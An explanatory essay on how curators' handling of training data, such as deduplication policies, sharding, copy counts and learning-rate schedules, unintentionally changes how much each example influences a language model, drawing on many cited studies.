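# How curators' unplanned handling of data shapes what AI models learn

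## What it means for a handling choice to influence a model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its knowledge and manners aren't written in by hand but learned from examples: web pages, books, computer code, sample conversations, and records of which of two answers a person preferred. Before training, people (and increasingly other programs) collect these examples, copy them, order them, discard some and label others. Each of these steps is a handling choice. Handling choices determine how much each example counts in training, though the people who make them may be thinking about something else, such as speed or storage. To say how much these choices unintentionally shape the finished model, we need to define influence and then measure it.

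### From raw documents to a trained model

Most of the raw material comes from the web. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that crawlers have gathered 250 billion pages, about 11 petabytes, since 2008. Software extracts the text from each page, filters discard much of it, and developers mix the rest with books, papers and code. Other software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

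The Allen Institute for AI has published the data and code for every later stage of one model family, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model trains on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, drawn from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion. Midtraining, a shorter stage, adds 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. The model then trains on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to learn to handle long documents. The resulting model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

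Everything after that is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample conversations. It then learns from preference data, which are pairs of answers with a record of which one a rater preferred. Developers can use these pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. They can also skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly, as Ettinger and colleagues did. Post-training datasets are small compared with pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) followed the Olmo 3 recipe for their own models and used 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, after 500 billion tokens of pretraining. Carelessly handling one preference pair therefore affects a much larger share of its training stage than carelessly handling one web page.

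Pretraining and fine-tuning both work by reducing a number called the loss. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did. If that probability was one half, the loss is about 0.7; if it was one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. A document's loss is the average over its tokens. The model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. For each parameter, the gradient of the loss shows how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats this with new examples many thousands of times.

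### Effective weight

With θ for the parameters, zᵢ for the i-th example and ℓ for the loss on one example, training looks for parameters that make this sum small:

L(θ) = w₁ℓ(z₁; θ) + w₂ℓ(z₂; θ) + … + wₙℓ(zₙ; θ)

The number wᵢ is the weight of example i. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) treat a whole dataset as just a list of these weights, where a zero means that the example is left out. Much of data handling can be described this way. Albalak and colleagues describe a filter as a rule that gives each document a zero or a one, and mixing as a rule that may give it any whole number of copies. A page accidentally included three times has weight three, even if nobody counted the copies.

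The formula leaves out time. A real training run takes one small batch of examples after another, and each step has the form

new θ = old θ − η × (sum of the batch's gradients)

where η is the step size, which developers usually vary over the run. An example acts whenever one of its copies turns up in a batch, with a force proportional to η at that moment, and on parameters that all the earlier batches have already moved. The *effective weight* of an example is how strongly it counts in training once one allows for copies, position and filtering. Adding up the step sizes over all its appearances gives a rough figure. A filtered document gets zero. A document with three copies gets three times the ordinary amount if the step size stays constant, and a document that appears only near the end, when the steps have shrunk, gets less. The figure is rough because it ignores what the model had already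 learned by the time the example arrived.

### Influence

Effective weight describes what goes into training. *Influence* describes what comes out: the change in a model's behaviour if one example were removed, or counted more or less, and the model retrained. In the simplest case the example is removed altogether, and the result is its leave-one-out effect:

leave-one-out effect of z = B(model trained without z) − B(model trained with z)

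B can be any measurable quantity, such as the loss on a test question or the rate at which the model refuses a request. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) write that statisticians have used the idea since at least 1982, and that applying it to n examples requires training n + 1 models. In practice even that is too few. The starting parameters and the shuffling vary from run to run, so the same data can yield different models, and influence has to be averaged over many retrainings.

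*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that an influence is well defined only when one specifies the behaviour, the change made to the example, and the way the altered model is trained. The paper tests this on a simple classifier of clothing pictures, small enough to compute the altered models accurately. Removing examples and giving them extra weight led to different rankings of which examples mattered most. Someone studying a handling choice therefore needs to pick the change that matches it. To measure the effect of accidental copying, for example, they should compare ten copies of a page with one copy, whereas the leave-one-out effect compares ten copies with none.

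An example with a large effective weight does not necessarily have a large influence. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Marie Curie's birth in Warsaw, a fact that dozens of differently worded articles may state. If any three of them are enough to teach the fact, deleting one article changes nothing, even if the corpus contains five copies of it, but deleting all the articles removes the fact. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) describes clusters like this, in which no single member matters much but the whole cluster does. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) notes that two near-duplicates may each seem highly influential alone, yet adding both has roughly the same effect as adding one. Summing the separate effects of redundant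 examples therefore overstates the effect of adding them together and understates the effect of removing them together. Conversely, a page that appears only once can have a large influence on one answer if nothing else in the corpus covers the subject.

Handling choices set weights directly. Whether a changed weight then changes the model is an empirical matter, and counting copies will not settle it.

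### What makes an influence unplanned

*The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) traces how headings and other layout marks got into, or dropped out of, the big public text collections through choices made for different reasons. The developers of Llama 3, a model from Meta, made their choice for its effect on the model. They removed the marks of Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists, because they had found that it harmed a model trained mainly on web text. The many heading marks in Books3, a collection of books that made up 12% of a widely used corpus, came from an inherited default. The script that produced the collection ran a standard converter at its default settings, and a comment in the script traces the same converter to an earlier book collection. The makers of a third corpus, DCLM, picked their text extractor because it ran eight times faster than the alternative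 at the same benchmark quality. It also kept about 10% more text, including section titles, so the extra titles were a by-product of a choice made for speed.

A single choice can be planned in one respect and unplanned in another. The curators of C4, an early and much reused web corpus, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. They planned the rule to remove junk, but it also removed headings, which do not end in full stops. "Unplanned" therefore has to describe an effect of a choice, and *unplanned influence* is influence that an example gains from a handling choice nobody made for that purpose. Later testing can make an effect planned. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) tested C4's rules against a benchmark, kept most of them, and dropped the punctuation rule because it deleted too much text. The surviving rules were then planned with respect to benchmark scores, but not with respect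 to whose style of writing they favour, which the test did not measure.

Such choices can be called unconscious in the sense that nobody considered their effect and decided on it. The word implies nothing about hidden motives or anyone's state of mind, and the people involved can be aware that nobody made the decision. For *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) interviewed ten people who worked on datasets at Google. All of them checked data by looking over a handful of examples, and one said of the subsets contributed by various teams that "they get added and nobody really reviews it because you can't." Interviews with ten people at one company some years ago are thin evidence about the industry, but they show how a missing decision can look to the people involved.

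A handling choice is often invisible to outsiders. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases. Of the 27 that offered the finished model but little of its training material, 14 explained the purpose of their data processing well enough to meet the audit's standard, and ten described the methods. Someone may have thought about a choice that went undocumented, but readers cannot tell whether it was a tested decision or an old default.

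Suppose a colleague shows a curator that a filter she inherited removes most text in a certain dialect, so the model will handle that dialect badly, and she keeps the filter anyway. If she keeps it because she wants less of the dialect in the model, the influence is planned from then on. If she keeps it because replacing it would delay the training run, she foresees the effect but isn't choosing the filter for that purpose, so by the definition above the influence is still unplanned. It is no longer unconscious, though, because she has now made a decision that she can be asked to defend. This seems right, since the warning changes her responsibility but not how the filter affects the model.

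The definition also distinguishes unplanned influence from source bias, deliberate curation and poisoning. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that large datasets over-represent dominant viewpoints. That bias is in the source material and would reach the model even if the handling were neutral. Holding the raw documents fixed and varying how they are handled isolates the effect of handling. Handling can also add to source bias, for instance when deduplication misses repeated documents that express an already common viewpoint. Deliberate curation differs in purpose. Tice and colleagues, for example, added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems in order to change how their model behaved. Poisoning is also deliberate, but the purpose is that of an attacker, who plants examples to manipulate the model without the curators' knowledge.

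### The argument and its weak points

Four premises together would support the conclusion that AI models get some of their dispositions from data handling that nobody thought of as shaping the models.

Premise 1 is that people make handling choices without regard to influence. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, wrote that "empirically unsupported intuitions" often guide the design of pretraining data. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), which reports more than 200 controlled comparisons, says the field still needs to advance from "intuition-driven practice". *FLUX* (2026) finds that pipelines for web text mostly share the same generic rules and differ in how aggressively they apply them. The main objection is that developers do test their choices. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, report that data teams at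 leading companies routinely train small trial models to compare ways of preparing data. As early as 2021, *Scaling Language Models* described training 1.4-billion-parameter models to check each stage of its filtering.

Premise 2 is that these choices change effective weights or create spurious regularities, meaning patterns that come from the handling rather than the subject matter and that a model may learn as if they were informative. Redundancy counts against this premise, as does the possibility that models ignore many such patterns. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) notes that data that helped form an ability may become redundant later in the same run. When Freeburg changed the notation of headings but left the text alone, the models' use of long-range context did not change measurably.

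Premise 3 is that training does not average out the distortions, because handling errors lean in one direction, whereas random errors in a large dataset tend to cancel. The best-known contrary result comes from *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018), which tested giving some training examples more weight than others. The weights mattered early in training, but their effect faded with each further pass over the data, as long as the network could fit all of it. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiment with small image classifiers and found the same pattern.

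Premise 4 is that the effects appear in a model's behaviour, including behaviour that expresses values. Tice and colleagues had their models choose between pairs of actions, one of which was misaligned, or contrary to what the developers would want. When about 1% of the training text consisted of stories and articles about AI systems acting well, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short moral reflections into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. After identical post-training, models trained on the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. Both groups changed the data on purpose, so their results show that pretraining data can affect expressed values, but not whether unplanned handling does.

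The objection to premise 4 is that post-training comes last and targets behaviour directly, so it may overwrite what the model learned from earlier data. Tice and colleagues found that post-training weakened the effects of their documents. After post-training, one of their models trained on extra stories about AI systems behaving badly made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained without them. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, the gains shrank when the post-training conversations did not match the character that pretraining had taught.

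## Duplicates: how copies add weight

Copying is the simplest way to change how much a document counts. Training on n copies multiplies the document's term in the loss, and its total contribution to the gradient, by n. Developers usually fix the number of training tokens in advance, so every extra copy also replaces another document. Once a model predicts a document well, the document's gradient shrinks, so the hundredth copy moves the parameters less than the first. Removing one copy only lowers the weight from n to n − 1, which is why leave-one-out scores tend to understate the influence of heavily copied documents.

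### Where the copies come from

Exact duplicates are identical copies, near-duplicates differ slightly in wording or format, and semantic duplicates have the same meaning in different words or another language. All three are common on the web. Most large text collections start from Common Crawl, which has archived the web repeatedly, so a page that stays online appears in many of its crawls. Sites also mirror and repost one another's pages.

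*K2-V2* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2025) describes building a corpus from 99 of these crawls for a model with 70 billion parameters. After filtering, 48.8 billion documents were left, and about 17% of those were exact duplicates. Among the near-duplicates that remained, small groups were typically versions of one page that somebody kept editing, such as a staff list. Groups of 1,000 or more were usually standard text that companies paste across many sites, such as disclaimers and terms and conditions. Each pasted copy adds one to the text's weight, even though the companies aren't trying to teach it to a language model.

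Text also repeats across documents that are otherwise different. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, removed near-duplicate documents from a web corpus and then counted the remaining lines. Lines occurring only once made up 54% of the text, and lines occurring more than 20 times made up 11%. The most frequent lines were mainly menus, advertisements and copyright notices. Lines with only a few copies were more varied and included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposted passages.

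Exact copies are easy to find, because a program can reduce each document to a short fingerprint and compare the fingerprints. To find near-duplicates, many teams use a method called MinHash. The program lists every run of, say, five consecutive words in each document. The similarity J of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs that appear in either. Comparing every pair directly would take far too long, so the program turns each run into a number with a scrambling function and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals J.

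*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), a web collection covering more than 1,000 languages, uses 14 groups of eight hash functions. Two documents match if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴, where J is the share of word runs the documents have in common. Documents that share three quarters of their word runs match about 77% of the time, and those that share half match about 5% of the time. The chosen settings therefore determine which documents count as near-duplicates. A translation shares almost no word runs with its original, so MinHash will almost never match the two.

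### What repetition costs the model overall

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues showed that removing exact and near-duplicates made training more efficient and made models less likely to recite their training text. The following year, in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues repeated a small fraction of the training data and measured how well the models predicted new text. As the number of repeats increased, the damage to the models' predictions rose and then fell. But they trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, which was far too many for the small models and too few for the large ones.

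Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, returned to the question, scaling the amount of text with model size. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on educational web pages from an already deduplicated corpus. The standard run used 20 tokens per parameter, and others used from a quarter to four times that amount. In every run with repeats, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once, and the other 10% came from a small pool of documents that each appeared R times. Raising R therefore concentrated the same amount of repeated text in fewer documents. In the largest model's standard run, the pool shrank from about 69 million tokens at R = 10 to about 690,000 at R = 1,000.

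An intermediate number of repeats did the most damage. The worst value of R was about 1,400 for the smallest model, with a pool of 50,000 tokens, and about 155 for the largest, with a pool of 4.5 million tokens. At the worst R, the loss on text kept out of training was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than in the matching run without repeats, with a median of 3.1%. The peaks were often broad, and in some sets of runs the loss fell only slightly at high R.

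A 3% rise in loss sounds minor, but loss falls so slowly as training grows that a small rise corresponds to a lot of compute, the amount of calculation that training uses. From the runs without repeats, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted the curve

L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

where C is compute and 2.365 is a floor that no amount of compute would get below. The largest model's worst run ended about 0.65 above the floor. With no repeats it would have ended about 0.57 above it. Reading the curve backwards, a run without repeats needs only 67% of the compute to reach the worse result. Repeating a tenth of the text in the most harmful way had therefore wasted a third of the training. For the smallest model the waste was 19%.

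To explain why the peak lies in the middle, the paper uses a toy model, a linear regression simple enough to solve exactly. Each outcome depends on many features, but the learner sees only some of them, and the rest act like noise. This noise averages out over many different examples, but all the copies of one example carry the same noise. In the formula for the error, r copies multiply an example's contribution to the signal by r and its contribution to the noise by r². The learner then fits the noise in the repeated examples as if it were a general pattern.

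The total harm is roughly the number of distinct repeated examples times the harm from each. The harm from each example grows with the number of copies, r, until the learner fits that example perfectly, after which more copies make no difference. Because repeated text has a fixed share of the training budget, the number of distinct repeated examples falls as r rises. The total harm therefore rises at first and then falls. A larger model can fit more repeated examples, which is consistent with the finding that bigger models did worst with fewer repeats of more documents.

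These models are very small. The largest has about a two-hundredth of the parameters of K2-V2. In the fitted trend, doubling a model's size roughly halves the worst repeat count. This can't continue indefinitely, because at around 60 billion parameters the worst count would be one, which means no repetition. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore treat the trend as a sign of the direction of change, not as an exact forecast for large models. They ran each setting once, kept the repeated share at 10%, and repeated documents word for word. Web deduplication tends to leave a few inexact copies of a great many pages, and how much those copies harm a large model is still an open question. Loss is also averaged over all sorts of text, so it can show that copies waste training, but not whether the copied text has changed a model's opinions or manners.

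### What the model remembers of the copied text

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied how duplication affects what models remember of the copied text itself. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, into which they inserted book passages, biographies, questions from standard tests and other short texts. They chose at random how many times to insert each text, from 0 to 256, so differences in what the models remembered can be attributed to the number of copies rather than to the kind of text that people tend to copy. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and the models did no worse on general tests than models trained without them.

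Models remembered a text better when the training data held more copies of it. On three of the standard tests, a single copy of a question raised accuracy on it. With 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could pick out a missing detail almost every time when the prompt supplied the rest of the biography. It did much worse when given only the person's name. With the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens remembered the text less well. Larger models needed fewer copies than smaller ones.

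The threshold also depends on how one tests for memory. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage made it measurably easier for the 8-billion-parameter model to predict, but a test of word-for-word recall showed no difference until there were 16 copies. Counting only the passages a model can recite will therefore miss much of the influence of copies.

The models often learned only narrowly from exact copies. Training on some of a test's questions mostly did not help them answer the others. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the models did worse on questions that differed only slightly from memorised ones than on entirely new questions.

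Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. At high copy counts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at recovering details from a name alone than the model trained on exact copies. But a model trained on paraphrased test questions failed to answer the originals. At least for facts about people, then, models gained more usable knowledge from paraphrases, which are the copies a deduplication program is most likely to miss.

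### Copies in other words

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, measured how similarly a model responds to two versions of the same text. They took 1,000 web pages and altered versions of them, and computed the gradient for each, which is the direction in which training on that text would move the model's parameters. The altered versions were translations into Chinese, French and German, and copies with swapped letters, missing words or odd capitals. In small models, the gradients of a page and its altered version were often no more alike than those of two unrelated pages, and depended mostly on surface features such as the language. The two gradients were more alike in stronger models, and became more alike as training went on. A translation therefore acts more like a second copy as a model becomes more capable. The experiment did not include paraphrases,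 although the theory behind it covers them and the biographies in Hubble suggest that they can behave similarly.

Kazdan and colleagues turn this into an effective sample size, the number of fully independent documents that would provide as much training signal:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K_eff)

Here n is the number of training documents, and K_eff is the effective number of distinct meanings among them. If w_z is the share of documents with meaning z, then K_eff is 1 divided by the sum of all the w_z². When K meanings are equally common, K_eff equals K. The symbol ρ (rho) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the gradient depends on a document's meaning rather than its wording. It is roughly the similarity between the gradients of two documents that mean the same thing.

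The formula comes from averaging n gradients after subtracting the part all documents share. Independent gradients partly cancel, so the squared length of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But any two documents have a 1/K_eff chance of sharing a meaning, and when they do, their gradients agree to the degree ρ and do not cancel. Each document has n − 1 others it might agree with, which gives the extra term ρ(n − 1)/K_eff.

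A million documents spread evenly over 100,000 meanings contain ten documents for each meaning. For a weak model with ρ = 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, and the effective sample is about 500,000. For a stronger model with ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 6 and the effective sample is about 167,000, so the stronger model gets less independent signal from the same data. Adding a second million documents with the same 100,000 meanings would raise the stronger model's effective sample only to about 182,000. If the ten documents for each meaning in the original million were exact copies, their gradients would be identical, so ρ would in effect be 1 and the effective sample would be about 91,000.

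K_eff summarizes a whole dataset in one number, so it can hide much of the dataset's variety. If half of all documents share a single meaning, K_eff cannot exceed 4 (1/0.5²), however varied the other half is. K_eff also doesn't show which meaning has become so common, which someone worried about unplanned influence would most want to know.

Semantic duplicates also seem to be more common in large corpora than small samples suggest. Kazdan and colleagues used a model to represent the meaning of about 190 million web pages as lists of numbers, then measured how close each page was to its nearest neighbour. As the corpus grew, this distance shrank at a steady, predictable rate up to about a million pages, but much faster beyond ten million.

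The evidence from training is weaker. The team lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognise translations, so they used exact copies as a stand-in and drew documents repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small pools barely hurt the smallest models, but the harm grew with model size. The paper acknowledges that exact copies are a worst case. A translation may also have benefits that the formula leaves out, such as teaching the model the other language.

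### Deduplication is a handling choice too

Curators who remove duplicates have to decide how many copies to keep and which ones. The K2 Team keep one document from each group of near-duplicates, and they prefer curated sources to Common Crawl and newer documents to older ones. Keeping the newest version is sensible for a staff list, but if the page is an organisation's policy, the earlier versions are lost and the model may never see that the policy changed. Wang and colleagues sometimes keep several copies of a passage, and choose them by the order of the documents' identification numbers.

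The scope of the search for duplicates matters as well. The makers of FineWeb, the English-language predecessor of FineWeb2, deduplicated each crawl separately, so a page that stayed online through 50 crawls could survive 50 times. The argument for this, as Penedo and colleagues summarise it, is that removing much more than the largest groups of duplicates may make models worse, because it raises the share of pages that are unique but poor. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that removing near-duplicate documents from the whole of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, shrank it from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion and slightly lowered the average score of a model trained on it, from 51.9 to 51.5 on eight benchmarks. For FineWeb2, however, Penedo and colleagues searched all the crawls together, one language at a time, and scores generally improved. The size of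 the gain varied widely between languages for no obvious reason.

Sometimes the number of surviving copies depends on how engineers split up the data. Searching an entire corpus for repeated passages is expensive, so teams often cut it into pieces called shards and search each one separately. Wang and colleagues work out what follows if the program deletes a passage whenever its shard contains another copy. With C copies scattered at random over N shards, the expected number of survivors is

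C × (1 − 1/N)^(C−1)

With 100 shards, a passage with 100 copies keeps about 37 of them, while a passage with 1,000 copies usually vanishes. If the same corpus is split into 1,000 shards, the passage with 1,000 copies keeps about 368. An engineer who picks the number of shards is probably thinking about memory and running time, so the effect on how many copies remain is a clear example of unplanned influence.

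Some teams remove all the copies and then add some back. The K2 Team write that thorough deduplication makes repetition "a design choice, not an accident". They include a web page three times if they found 2 to 5 copies, five times for 6 to 100, eight times for 101 to 1,000, and ten times for more than that. They chose these numbers by rule of thumb, with some help from small experiments. Penedo and colleagues considered the same scheme and objected that the most heavily copied documents are generally of lower quality. In their own version, called rehydration, they group documents by number of copies and measure the share of each group that their quality filters reject. The group with the lowest rejection rate gets a weight of 10, any group with a rate above the overall average gets 1, and the rest fall in between.

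The weight of a text therefore depends heavily on the policy:

| Policy | Text found once | Text found 4 times | Text found 1,200 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 1 | 4 | 1,200 |
| One copy in the whole corpus | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One copy per crawl | 1 | 1 to 4 | up to the number of crawls |
| Repeated passages, 100 random shards | 1 | 3.9 on average | close to 0 |
| *K2-V2* | 1 | 3 | 10 |
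| Penedo and colleagues | usually 1 | 1 to 10 | usually 1 |

The same disclaimer might count 1,200 times, ten times, once or not at all. Documents with more than 1,000 copies matter little to the corpus as a whole, since they supply less than 0.01% of the pretraining mix for K2-V2. Web pages with two to five copies matter much more. Together with practice questions that a model wrote about such pages, they supply about a quarter of the mix.

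### Whether copies signal quality

The obvious argument for keeping copies is that people tend to preserve and repost what is worth reading. If so, a document's copy count is useful information, and keeping exactly one copy discards it. The K2 Team take this view, and regard the number of years a document has stayed online as a simple but effective sign of quality.

The evidence supports a limited version of this. In French and most of the other languages that Penedo and colleagues checked, the filters rejected unusually large shares of the documents with no copies and of those with the most copies. They rejected documents in between least often. A low rejection rate does not prove quality, since a filter may pass documents for other reasons, but when the team trained separate models on documents with different copy counts, the results closely matched the pattern in rejection rates. Restoring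 copies according to these rates also generally improved benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues found that keeping a varying number of copies of each passage, with fewer for long or very common ones, scored slightly better on benchmarks than keeping just one (52.9 against 52.1).

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) offer stronger support for deliberate repetition in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They compared heavily filtered datasets with the collections they were drawn from, which were ten times larger. With suitable changes to the training recipe, up to ten passes over the filtered data could beat a single pass over the larger collection, across widely different compute budgets. They could also build better datasets for a given number of tokens by choosing the number of copies separately for each document.

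This is consistent with the damage that Chudnovsky and colleagues measured. Ten passes over a whole dataset repeat every document equally, so none counts for more than another. In the harmful runs, a small pool of documents took up a tenth of the training, and each one appeared hundreds of times as often as other documents. Nobody had selected that pool for quality, whereas Fang and colleagues repeated data that had passed a strict filter. Their result is a good reason to repeat documents that somebody has chosen and tested, but a much weaker reason to trust the counts in a raw crawl. Those counts also depend on how long a site stayed online and how many companies pasted in the same terms and conditions, whether or not anyone who copied the text agreed with it.

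## The order of training examples

Two documents that appear equally often in the training data can still affect a model by different amounts, because the step size varies over a training run and later batches can partly undo what earlier ones changed. Developers often decide when an example appears for reasons unrelated to the example.

### Weights in a running average

The simplest case is a program that estimates an average. It keeps an estimate m and, on reading each new number x, moves the estimate a fraction s of the way towards it:

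new m = old m + s(x − old m) = (1 − s) × old m + s × x

The newest number enters with weight s, and every later step multiplies that weight by 1 − s. After T steps, the number read at step t has weight

s(1 − s)^(T−t)

With s = 0.1, the last number has a weight of 0.1, and one read 20 steps earlier has a weight of about 0.012, roughly an eighth as much.

The imbalance disappears if the step size shrinks as 1/t. The number read at step t then enters with weight 1/t, and the later steps multiply it by t/(t+1), then (t+1)/(t+2), and so on up to (T−1)/T. Everything cancels except 1/T, so all the numbers weigh the same and the program computes an ordinary average. If the step size instead falls to zero, the last numbers count for almost nothing. For a run of 100 numbers, the shares of the final estimate are:

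| Position of the number | Step size always 0.1 | Step size 1/t | Step size falling steadily from 0.1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 10 steps before the last | 3.5% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 20 steps before | 1.2% | 1% | 1.7% |
| 50 steps before | 0.05% | 1% | 1.4% |
| 90 steps before | under 0.001% | 1% | 0.1% |

With the falling step size, the number with the most weight comes 32 steps before the last.

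### How the learning-rate schedule sets weights

The step size is called the learning rate, and the plan for how it changes during a run is called the learning-rate schedule. After a short warm-up, a cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually over the rest of the run. A warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps it constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end.

A language model is much more complicated than a running average, but a similar formula applies to it. Most developers train with an algorithm called AdamW, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction ηλ at each step before adding the new update. Here η is the learning rate and λ is a constant called the weight decay. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, write the final parameters as a weighted sum of all the updates, in which update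 i has weight

ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

If the learning rate is constant, this is the running-average formula with ηλ in place of s. The weights apply to updates, though, and an old update may stop being useful once the rest of the model has changed. The formula alone overstates how well models retain early data, so Bergsma and colleagues add a correction.

They also measured retention directly by training models on shuffled data, then testing each finished model on its own training batches in the order it had seen them. Position affected retention, as the loss dipped at certain points in the run. The location of these dips depended mainly on the learning-rate schedule and the other optimizer settings. For each of three schedules, they then trained ten models of 610 million parameters, inserting the same amount of code-rich text into a different tenth of the run each time. Under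 every schedule, the model that received this text where the dip was deepest learned the most about code. One schedule cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the steps. The best place for the code-rich text under that schedule was before the cut, even though the loss on new text kept falling afterward.

Developers usually choose a learning-rate schedule for reasons unrelated to the order of the data. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) recommend lowering the learning rate linearly to zero because this averages out more of the gradient noise. In their tests, a model trained this way on 80 tokens per parameter reached a lower loss than one trained on 200 tokens per parameter with the common schedule that stops at a tenth of the peak. A developer who switches schedules to use 60% less compute also lowers the weight of whatever text comes last, perhaps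 without intending to.

### Saving chosen data for last

Many developers deliberately save their best data for the end of training. Olmo 3 did this in its midtraining stage, and the 13-billion-parameter version of its predecessor, OLMo 2, used its chosen mix for the last 5.7% of training. The usual reason is that models forget, so they should best retain what they learn last. But the learning rate is normally falling at the same time.

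Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, describe the learning rate as an implicit importance weight on every example. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text, either shuffled or sorted from the lowest quality score to the highest. With a constant learning rate, sorting produced better models than shuffling. Much of that advantage disappeared under standard schedules, which lowered the rate almost to zero. They recovered the advantage by lowering the rate only moderately and averaging the parameters from several late points in the run. This combination raised benchmark scores by an average of 1.64% over shuffled data with a standard schedule.

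The learning rate schedule can reverse which order is better. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs. In one set, a 630-million-parameter model already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text was trained on another 21 billion tokens, a fixed share of them mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout this additional training, the model predicted mathematical text better if the mathematics came early, mixed with web text, than if it all came at the end. When the rate stayed constant, the model did best with all the mathematics at the end. The best results overall came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only in the last 10% to 40% of the part of training that included mathematics.

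Two reports that address the question briefly also found that concentrating selected data at the end of training can lower performance under a cosine learning-rate schedule. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), extra curated data in the final 10% of training slightly lowered the score with a cosine schedule, but gave the best score of four configurations with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) mentions early experiments with a cosine schedule where putting the target data at the end did worse than spreading it evenly.

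Meta's Llama 3 models are an extreme case. The developers ended training with practice problems in mathematics, which greatly helped the model with 8 billion parameters but not the one with 405 billion. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model was trained on only 40 million tokens in this phase, in batches of 16 million. That is about three steps, at a learning rate that was already tiny and falling to zero, so the problems had almost no influence on the model. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, though they worked it out from the published recipe and didn't retrain the model.

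Batch size also affects how much influence each example has. Training programs usually average the gradients in a batch, so each example's share of a step is the learning rate divided by the number of examples in the batch. In *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this to give late data more weight. They cut the batch size when the better data arrived, kept it low for a while, then raised it again to reduce noise. For a 15-billion-parameter model midtrained on 108 billion tokens, average accuracy over 14 benchmarks was 1.70 points higher than with a warmup-stable-decay schedule and 2.98 points higher than with a cosine schedule. In ordinary pretraining, engineers need large batches to keep their hardware busy, so a batch size chosen for the hardware also affects how much each example counts.

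Specialized data sometimes works better when it is introduced early than when it is saved for the end of training. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) trained small models from the Pythia family, a set of public models built for studying training, on 128 billion tokens. Some runs switched to a mixture with 20% computer code after 12.6 billion tokens, and others switched to pure code after 83 billion. The models given the early mixture saw about half as much code, yet after fine-tuning on Python they predicted code better and had forgotten less about ordinary web text. Liu and colleagues suggest that models adapt less easily late in training. But they used a cosine schedule, so the late code also arrived when the training steps were smaller.

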